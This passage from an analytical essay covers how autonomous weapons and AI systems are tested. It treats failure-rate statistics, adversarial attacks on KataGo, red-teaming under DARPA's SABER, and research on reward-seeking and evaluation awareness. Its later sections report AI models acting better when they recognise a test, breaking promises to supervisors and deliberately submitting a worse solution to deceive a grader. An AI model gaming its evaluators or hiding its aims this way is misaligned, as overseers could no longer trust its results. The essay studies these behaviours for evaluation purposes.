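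Detecting failures is also difficult. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that decides when a self-driving car needs a safety intervention. Some logs record only that the software was wrong, not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The paper shows that such a log can support dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Similarly, a drone log that records only "target missed" doesn't show whether the drone flew past a launcher or attacked an airport. And if a safety officer stops an attack, the testers must reconstruct what the drone would have hit.

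Even when every condition holds, a clean record is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run without failure for a further time t is:

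t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has a one-half probability of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, 400 clean trials give the drone roughly even odds of passing another 400 under the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini add that, when they wrote, there was no way to test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another.

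### When combat has a different mix

The 0.75% bound covers only launchers like those on the range. If 30% of launchers in combat keep their radars off, the drone could fail against all of them without contradicting its test record. Its overall failure rate could then reach 30%, or slightly more if it also missed some transmitting launchers.

Now suppose that the air force replaces 40 of the trials with trials against silent launchers, and the drone passes all 400. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 7.2% for silent launchers, based on 40 trials, and 0.83% for transmitting ones, based on 360. Weighting these bounds by their shares in combat gives:

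0.3 × 7.2% + 0.7 × 0.83% ≈ 2.7%

Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the evaluator can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Replacing a tenth of the trials has reduced the possible failure rate from 30% to 2.7%.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a better bound by considering all the trials together. If a share pᵢ of real situations belongs to class i, and the system has passed nᵢ tests in that class, the upper bound is approximately:

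largest value of (pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/a)

Here a is the accepted chance of error, so ln(1/a) is about 3 at 95% confidence. For the drone, p/n is 0.3/40 for silent launchers and 0.7/360 for transmitting ones. The first ratio is larger and gives a bound of about 2.2%, which is lower than 2.7% even though the confidence is higher. Adding the separate bounds allowed for a drone that was as bad as possible against both kinds of launcher, but such a drone would have only a one in 400 chance of passing every trial.

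The formula also shows how to divide up the trials. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate if the drone passes all 400:

| Trials with radar off / on | If 30% of launchers in combat are silent | If 60% are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 400 | Just over 30% | Just over 60% |
| 40 / 360 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 120 / 280 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 200 / 200 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Matching the trials to the expected mix gives the lowest bound, but an even split is safer if the evaluator doesn't know the mix. To guarantee a bound of 0.75% for any share of silent launchers, the air force would need 400 trials of each kind. That would double the number of trials, but the evaluator would not have to guess how often enemy crews switch off their radars.

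Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme example, in which a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes. If real use has the same mix, the upper bound is 0.1%. But one class accounts for only six of the tests, and if its share of real use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests to that class lowers the bound to about 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class restores the original 0.1%, as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points.

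The method covers only classes that someone has defined, and it assumes that the tests within each class are typical of that class in real use. If all 40 silent launchers stood in the open, the trials would show little about silent launchers under trees. The evaluator would have to treat launchers under trees as a separate class and run separate trials for them.

### Very low failure rates

It takes about 30,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. At ten flights a day, that is more than eight years of testing. If the drone fails once along the way, the total required rises to about 47,000 trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean trials.

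In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through the same problem for systems such as aircraft controls. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

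They also looked at two possible shortcuts. One is to find and fix faults, then extrapolate from the improvement. In one program they examined, fixing six faults cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But each remaining fault would take longer to find, and they projected that the last one that needed fixing, the 23rd, would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. Two versions will rarely fail together if their failures are independent, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. A second, separately trained network that approved the launcher drone's targets would carry the same risk. If both networks trained in a simulator where every launcher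 transmitted, both might rely on that signal.

Most weapons don't need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. An air force may accept a drone that misses one launcher in 100, and about 300 clean trials could support that rate. It would probably want a much lower limit on attacks on hospitals or its own troops.

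Testing the dangerous condition directly can reduce the number of trials needed to support such a limit. Suppose commanders want the drone to strike a hospital in fewer than one mission in 10,000, and expect one mission in 100 to involve a launcher beside a hospital. The drone must then strike the hospital in less than 1% of those missions. About 300 clean trials beside a mock hospital would support this, instead of 30,000 ordinary missions. This reduction depends on the one-in-100 estimate and on the drone behaving the same way beside the mock hospital as it would beside a real one.

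Simulation is another way to reach large numbers. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result are completely trustworthy. A million clean simulated flights would give a bound of three in a million for the simulated drone in the simulated world. If there is even a 1% chance that the simulator omits something important, that doubt is far larger than the bound.

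Fixing a problem can also invalidate some of the evidence already collected. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair could make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure. This is a particular concern for neural networks, because retraining can change their behavior in situations unrelated to the repair. If the drone fails against silent launchers and its developers retrain it, the 400 earlier successes came from a different policy, so the evaluator should repeat at least some of the trials with the radar on.

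### Which wrong objectives testing can reach

A short test before fielding can reveal a wrong objective when someone has named the cue, testers can separate it from the target, and the drone follows the cue most of the time. The objective "attack radar emitters" meets all three conditions, so a dozen flights or an afternoon of simulation should expose it. If a drone with that objective reaches combat, the test plan was at fault.

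Testers need more flights when a drone follows the proxy only occasionally, or only when several cues coincide. If it errs under just one combination of the eleven features, they may need all 2,048 flights to find that combination. Rare but serious mistakes also require many clean trials, because the evaluator needs a very low bound on their rate. Other conditions are expensive to stage, such as a launcher that takes its data from a radar miles away. Simulation can reduce both the number of real flights and the expense of staging them, to the extent that the evaluator can justify trusting the simulator.

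Testing cannot reliably detect a learned objective that depends on an unidentified feature present with the target in every trial, and it cannot detect one that differs from the intended objective only in conditions that do not exist yet. More trials of the same kind provide no evidence about either. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission results and black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot by themselves verify that an autonomous system's decisions are dependable. To detect these objectives, the evaluator would need evidence from the training data or the inside of the network. The evaluator should also state any failure-rate bound together with the conditions that the trials covered.

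## The enemy as a searcher for untested conditions

Chance events will sometimes reveal a wrong objective in combat. A ship may switch on its radar near the launcher drone's route, or a launcher's generator may fail and silence its signal. Such events happen about equally often whatever the drone has learned. But an enemy who notices how the drone reacts can create the same condition on purpose, in every mission and against every drone that runs the same policy.

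### From one mission in 100 to nearly all of them

Suppose the drone has learned to attack radar emitters, and in 1% of missions it encounters some other emitter before it finds a launcher. In 1,000 missions, it will attack the wrong target about ten times.

Suppose the enemy surrounds each launcher with nine cheap emitters that imitate its signal. A drone that picks one of the ten signals at random will hit a decoy 90% of the time. A drone with the intended objective would inspect each decoy, see no launcher and fly on.

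The enemy needs some time to discover the flaw. Let p be the natural rate of wrong attacks, q the rate once the enemy exploits the flaw, and T the number of missions before that happens. The expected number of wrong attacks in N missions is:

pT + q(N − T)

If the enemy understands the flaw after 100 missions, the drone makes about 811 wrong attacks in 1,000 missions instead of ten. Even if the enemy takes 500 missions to understand it, the drone makes 455.

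A deliberate opponent also changes what evaluators can conclude from a clean test record. The earlier bounds on the drone's failure rate weighted silent and transmitting launchers by their shares in combat. But enemy crews control those shares by choosing when to turn on their radars, so evaluators have to use the bound for the worst condition the crews can create. After 40 clean trials against silent launchers and 360 against transmitting ones, that bound is 7.2%. If no trial included a decoy emitter, the bound for decoys is 100%.

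### A superhuman Go program that lost to a weak player

The clearest experiments on deliberate search come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so it always had a strong opponent in training.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. They gave this attacker "gray-box" access: it could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not read the numbers inside it. The attacker played many games against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with older, weaker ones. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

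The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and searched for an attack again.

The second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where visits measure how far the program searches ahead. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

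Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo only by steering the game into positions that it plays badly. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A safety monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that the expert beat a top KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that when Shin, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, the organisers gave Shin two stones and a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal.

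Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either flaw before a directed search found them.

### Defences that stopped the previous attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the second, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the convolutional design had caused the flaw.

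More recently, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, combined the two designs in one network. The original attacker played this network in 720 games that started from positions already containing a ring, and won far fewer than it did against a conventional network.

The table shows how often attackers won against each defence.

| Defence | Original attacker | Newly trained attackers |
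|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing early | 0% | 96% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 56% at 65,536 against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 for a different attacker |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Mixed network | 24%, down from 70% | Not tested |

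Like the mixed network, the vision transformer did well against the original attacker, but it lost most of its games once the researchers tuned that attacker against it. The mixed network might also lose to an attacker tuned against it. A test that reuses an old attack mainly shows whether the developers have defended against that attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that resisting any fixed attack takes little computing. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to withstand them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work as a defence.

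Developers can also train a system against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, League and PSRO, in a two-player game. These agents were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. But when the researchers froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it, every new opponent eventually won more than half its games.

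Research on fooling neural networks in general has followed the same course. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has left open. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which training against simple attacks led to multi-stage attacks, a new defence countered those, and other researchers then broke that defence.

### Did KataGo have the wrong objective?

The ring attack seems to exploit a gap in KataGo's skill. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the program has too little data to learn them well. KataGo still plays to win, but it misjudges which stones will survive.

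One of the newer attacks is closer to the drone's problem. It gets KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions will stop it from recapturing. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the rule did. The rule almost never matters, and similar shapes turn up in real games where they are harmless. The developer's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those games. If so, it learned a cue that was reliable in training, much as the drone learned to rely on the radar signal.

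The passing trick is the most plausible example of a wrong objective. Before counting the score, human players normally agree to remove stones that cannot survive. KataGo would probably have won under that method, but the rules it was playing under counted those stones. An observer could say that KataGo was competently pursuing victory under a different scoring system, or simply that it got the score wrong.

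The Go experiments therefore provide little evidence that enemies will find wrong objectives in particular. An attacker that trains only to win will exploit the first weakness it finds, and most of those found so far seem to be gaps in skill. The launcher drone's wrong objective, though, would be among its easiest weaknesses to find, because a crew can trigger it by turning off a radar.

### Eight Marines and a person detector

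People can find such weaknesses without a computer. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. A squad of US Marines worked out within a day how to get past a person-detection system developed under DARPA's Squad X program. According to Business Insider, two of them hid under a cardboard box and another walked holding fir branches. The system detected none of the eight Marines.

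According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect "humans walking", and some of the Marines approached by somersaulting. Almost nobody does this by chance, so a trial with ordinary pedestrians could have produced a nearly perfect score, but these Marines did it deliberately every time.

This was still a failure to recognise people, and nothing in the account suggests that the system was skilfully doing something else. The account is also second-hand, concerns an experimental system, and comes with no published data on how many approaches the Marines tried. It supports the narrower point that the Marines needed neither a copy of the software nor a technical understanding of it to find several ways past the system.

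### How a red team plays the enemy

The obvious response is to have a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attack the weapon before the real enemy can. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists adversarial testing among its methods. The evaluator has to decide who will be on the red team, what its members may know and do, and when they will stop.

DARPA is trying to build such a team through a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with complete control over the data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* reports that there was no known set-up for assessing the vulnerabilities of military AI already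 in use.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the working rules. Some contractors develop attacks, another combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries them out alongside the contractors. The targets are a ground vehicle and a drone, each with a human supervisor. The attackers may place printed patches in the scene, use electronic warfare, break into the system's software or corrupt its training data.

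The team will work with four levels of access, from "white-box" to "hidden-box". Varying the access shows what an enemy would need. Keeping the launcher drone out of enemy hands offers some protection if a red team can defeat it only with a full copy of its policy, but secrecy offers very little if the team can do it by watching the drone from the ground.

Each SABER exercise lasts at least seven days. Every exercise has to end, so a clean result shows only that one team found no problems with limited time and effort. The formula that turned 400 clean trials into an upper bound of 0.75% does not apply here, because a red team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy will do.

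The attacks on the Go program KataGo show how much it matters when a red team stops searching. Training the passing attacker took about 20 days on one graphics processor, while training the ring attacker took about 2,200. A red team limited to 100 processor-days could have found the first attack, confirmed that the patch worked, and declared KataGo safe. Its report would have been more useful if it had stated how much the team had searched.

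SABER began with four months of planning, to be followed by nine months with four exercises, including tests on uncrewed ground vehicles, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. The public record appears to contain plans and awards like these but no test results. Contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, so unpublished results may exist.

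Even a full set of results might not show whether the systems had learned wrong objectives, because SABER measures how far the red team degrades a system and its supervisor's decisions. A vehicle that stops and one that drives expertly to the wrong place could receive the same score. An evaluator would want to count these failures separately, as in the robot experiments that recorded how often an arm had competently done the wrong task. SABER also excludes large language models and does not work on defences, although the red team will give feedback to the people who operate the target systems.

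A red team could start testing the launcher drone in a simulator, using a copy of its policy. The team would control only what an enemy crew could change, such as the radar, the decoys, the nets and the launcher's position. A search program would look for arrangements that led to a wrong strike, using a scoring rule written by people who had not designed the drone's reward. The testers would then stage the most damaging arrangements on the range and record whether the drone lost its way or flew capably to the wrong target. After the developers had fixed the drone, the red team would train a new search program instead of rerunning the old one.

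### The enemy's response comes after the tests

A red team can copy the enemy's present equipment and habits, but the enemy will change both in response to the drone. Nobody has a reason to buy hundreds of decoy emitters to defeat a drone not yet in service. The natural rate of 1% describes conditions without the drone, so it stops being a useful forecast once the drone has destroyed a few launchers. The enemy can then also study the wreckage and question surviving crews.

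*AutoDojo* (2026) describes this disadvantage in a different setting. Its program tests AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in text they read. If developers train a detector to spot those instructions, the program repeats its search against the new detector, so the attacker "always moves last and adapts to whatever was deployed".

The defences that did best against it restricted where the agent could get the details of its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A comparable rule for the drone would forbid any strike until the camera had confirmed a launcher. Decoy emitters could still waste the drone's time, but it would not attack them because of their signals alone. The enemy would then try to fool the camera, as the Marines did with a cardboard box.

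The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for systems that work against adaptive adversaries, but a test before fielding can include only the adaptations that someone has imagined or had time to find. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testing has to continue throughout a system's life because "the adversary always gets a vote". Systems may need updates within hours or days, so specially qualified people in combat units might do some of that testing. Engineers already change the frequencies of drones in Ukraine at close to this pace.

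### What limits the enemy

All this may overstate what a real enemy can do. The Go attackers played as many games as they liked against an exact copy of a victim that never changed. An enemy crew sees the drone briefly, under fire, and may not survive to describe what happened. The ring attacker also did much worse against two other strong Go programs that it had not trained on, winning only 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

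Limited access is an obstacle, but probably a temporary one. The Go expert beat several of these programs by hand after understanding the general idea of the attack. If the enemy recovers a working drone, computing power should not delay an attack for long, since 1,000 processors could in principle complete the ring attacker's 2,200 processor-days of training in just over two days.

Enemy crews may not need to understand the drone. If crews that keep their radars off survive more often, others will copy them without knowing why it works. Crews also already have another reason to keep their radars off, because some missiles home in on radar signals. The condition that reveals the drone's wrong objective could therefore become common before anyone searches for it.

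A stronger objection is that the enemy may not care how the drone fails. A launcher crew trying to survive is as safe if the drone crashes as if it flies skilfully past. Jamming or smoke may be easier than an elaborate deception, and both make the drone fail at its task rather than skilfully pursue the wrong one. The enemy's efforts would then make the drone less reliable without making wrong objectives any more visible. The ring attack and the Marines' tricks are consistent with this view.

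A wrong objective gives the enemy some control over the weapon, which a crash does not. If the drone hunts radar signals, the enemy can place an emitter near the attacker's own troops or beside a hospital, and the drone would use its skill to attack the wrong place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that behavioural manipulation and other attacks could turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". This is an argument about incentives, and only records of actual attacks would show how often enemies manage to redirect a weapon rather than merely disable it.

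The enemy also gives something away with each use of an exploit. Once drones start hitting decoys, the air force can see the pattern and retrain them, and the Go experiments suggest that fixing a known attack is relatively cheap. Suppose the enemy needs T missions to find each new flaw and the air force needs R missions to repair it. Over many such cycles, the drone's rate of wrong attacks is:

(pT + qR) / (T + R)

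With p at 1%, q at 90%, and both T and R at 100 missions, the drone attacks the wrong thing in about 46% of missions. If the air force repairs each flaw in ten missions, the rate falls to 9%. The rate is also 9% if repairs still take 100 missions but the enemy takes ten times as long to find each flaw, because for fixed p and q the rate depends only on the ratio of T to R.

The calculation assumes that the enemy can always find another flaw as serious as the last, and that repairs do not introduce new flaws. R includes the time it takes to repeat earlier trials after each repair.

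## Systems that can tell a test from an operation

Randomized layouts, red teams and separating tests all depend on someone scoring what the system does. A system with the proxy objective "do what the testers reward" earns full marks from every scorer.

### A proxy that no scored trial can expose

Suppose an air force builds a planning assistant on a large language model. The assistant reads intelligence reports and proposes strikes on air-defence launchers, and a panel of officers scores its proposals in exercises. When the panel scores correctly, the proposal that best serves the intended objective also pleases the panel, so the exercises cannot distinguish an assistant that pursues that objective from one that seeks the panel's approval.

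When the panel makes a mistake, the two objectives lead to different proposals, but the scores favor the wrong one. If the officers mistake a well-made decoy for a real launcher, an assistant whose objective is their approval will propose striking it and score well, while one whose objective is to find real launchers will leave it alone and lose marks.

Testers could catch the first assistant by checking its proposals against better information than the panel had, such as a list of where the decoys stood. They could also watch what it does when it has no reason to expect to be scored. A range offers few chances for this second check, because good testers know where everything is and score every trial.

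Errors are much more likely to go unnoticed in combat than on the test range. Analysts may judge a strike from blurred video days later, or nobody may check it. If a weapon has learned a proxy that depends on whether its results are checked, the move from range to combat matters even if the terrain, the weather and the enemy's equipment stay the same. The proxy and the intended objective would also diverge on a quiet surveillance mission that nobody reviewed, so the problem is not limited to war.

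### Pleasing a scorer and recognising a test

A system can follow this proxy without representing testers at all. For example, the launcher drone could learn to set decoys on fire in view of the camera even if nothing in its network represents an analyst.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses "reward-seeking" only for a model that represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and acts on what it takes the grader to reward. The model may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. The definition covers both because they look the same while a grader is present.

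To deliberately behave differently in a test, a system must be able to tell tests from operations, have an aim that the testers would reject, and work out that behaving well during the test serves that aim. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour. It describes the boundaries between these motives as blurry and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

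A narrow missile seeker or the launcher drone could learn to please a scorer in the first sense, without knowing that it is doing so. It could also react to something found only on test ranges, such as a telemetry signal, but that would be just another misleading cue. Neither system knows what testing is, so neither could form a plan based on it.

A general-purpose language model could plausibly tell a test from an operation, because it has read a lot about tests, graders and military exercises. Armed forces also commonly label exercise messages with the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and a model used as a planning assistant would read that label too. Removing the label would make the test more realistic but could dangerously mislead the people taking part.

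### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To distinguish reward-seeking from obedience when both earn the same score, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, changed what the model believed its grader rewarded.

They used a language model to generate thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages about a fictional world. In this world the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For any feature f of the model's output, they then calculated:

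grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority opposes it) − (rate of f when the preferences are swapped)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The second authority is needed because a model that learns only that its grader likes f might infer that users like it too and produce it for their sake.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly, because capable models may interpret it as a trap. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between the grader's preference and the users' as a test and wrote the code users would prefer.

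The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The features were trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version and tested them on 14 coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four tasks the researchers examined most closely, and the results were mixed on the other two.

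The next tests measure honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but cannot finish its work without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the other version's on what it believed the grader wanted. An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would miss this and conclude that the late version was the more honest of the two. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

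### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other tasks, its results were slightly wrong for the copy trained to please users, which still leaned toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy.

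They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap on one style feature was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the unmodified version, but only 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, up from 2. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

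Cheating and reward-seeking can still occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that habitually skips difficult tests without ever reasoning about how it earns its reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may never cheat.

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions had received no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that the public used. The fictional documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, so the gap between the columns is more informative than any one rate.

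*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. But it does count against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. An air force would have to measure its own planning assistant, at several stages of training if the supplier kept the earlier versions.

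### Why varied training may favour pleasing the testers

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, including traits that merely accompany it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if each way of behaving spreads in proportion to the reward it earns, then after one round:

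change in a trait's share = covariance(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose the planning assistant reasons about the panel's tastes in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so one round raises the share by 0.009 / 0.51, from 10% to about 11.8%. If the success rates stay the same, more than half of attempts will include this reasoning after 13 rounds.

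*Trait Hitchhiking* includes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of each action. A second trait, which had no effect on reward, still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait at the start, its share could not change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. *Physics of RL*, a post on the same subject, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

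If the assistant makes 10,000 training attempts at one scenario, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the developers spread those attempts evenly over 100 scenarios, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 chances. Working out what the panel likes helps in every scenario, so it still has 10,000 chances.

*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis in a toy mathematical model. In the model, enough extra variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even when it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the extra variety needed by about the same factor.

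But the intended objective also works in every scenario, so variety alone removes the local tricks without giving panel-pleasing an advantage over doing the job properly. Scoring errors do give it an advantage. If the panel wrongly marks down 2% of correct proposals, an assistant with the intended objective scores at most 98%, while one that predicts the panel perfectly scores 100%. Under the same simple selection rule, perfect panel-pleasing would grow from 1% of attempts to half in about 230 rounds.

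Varied range trials could therefore remove one proxy and favour another, but only if developers retrain on the results or build several candidates and keep the one with the best score. Testing a finished policy does not by itself change it.

Switching off some radars remains a good idea for the launcher drone, because it cannot represent its testers. Varied scenarios are still worth having for the planning assistant, but a clean record across them is little evidence of whether it is trying to please the panel. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that adding training situations cannot penalise a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the score in each one.

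The link between varied training and reward-seeking is so far mainly a prediction. In the o3 experiments, grader-following increased as training went on, but the experiments did not compare narrow training with varied training of the same length.

### Models that notice a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, was already visible in 2025. In its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, Anthropic wrote that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did.

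Højmark and colleagues collect more recent findings from developers' reports on models' awareness of a grader during training. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic monitored the network's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, from June, researchers found that the network distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the network's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

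A system can notice that it is being graded without trying to deceive the grader. The clearest case of a model adjusting its work to deceive a grader is in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model's written reasoning is also incomplete. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

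A clean test record is weaker evidence about operations if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the planning assistant completes 400 exercises without a bad proposal but recognises 360 of them as exercises. If recognition changes its behaviour, only the other 40 are evidence about operations, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.75% to about 7.2%. The evaluator rarely knows how many exercises the assistant recognised, and counting those it identifies as exercises in writing may give too low a number.

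Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present. Mistaking a real operation for a test could be worse than the reverse. An assistant that took a real crisis for an exercise might propose strikes it would reject if it treated the consequences as real.

One partial remedy is to run the assistant alongside the staff of a real headquarters, on live data, without acting on its proposals. The incoming reports would then contain no signs of an exercise. But the trial would show only what the assistant proposes in response to events shaped by people's decisions, not its own, and a peacetime trial would not show what it proposes in a war.

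### Whether inspection can replace behavioural tests

A system's actions may not reveal which objective it has learned, so an evaluator may want to look for the objective inside the system. How well this works depends on how the system is built.

The cognitive instrumentation in the Department of Defense's guidebook is a set of logging tools inside the system that run during both testing and operation. Their records can help testers distinguish a coding error from a faulty sensor, a weak algorithm or too little training data. If the records from a single flight showed that the launcher drone had recognised a silent launcher and flown on, they would be strong evidence that its objective was wrong.

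The engineers have to build these tools into the drone, which can be expensive, and the volume of data may overwhelm the testers. The guidebook also acknowledges that resources for cognitive instrumentation are currently lacking. The method works only if the system has intermediate steps to record. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no step where it labels anything a launcher.

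A policy that people can read would avoid this problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) develops a way to train decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one quantity. In the thesis's example, a bank checks whether an applicant already has a loan, then whether the balance is at least 10,354.5, then whether the applicant is older than 26.5.

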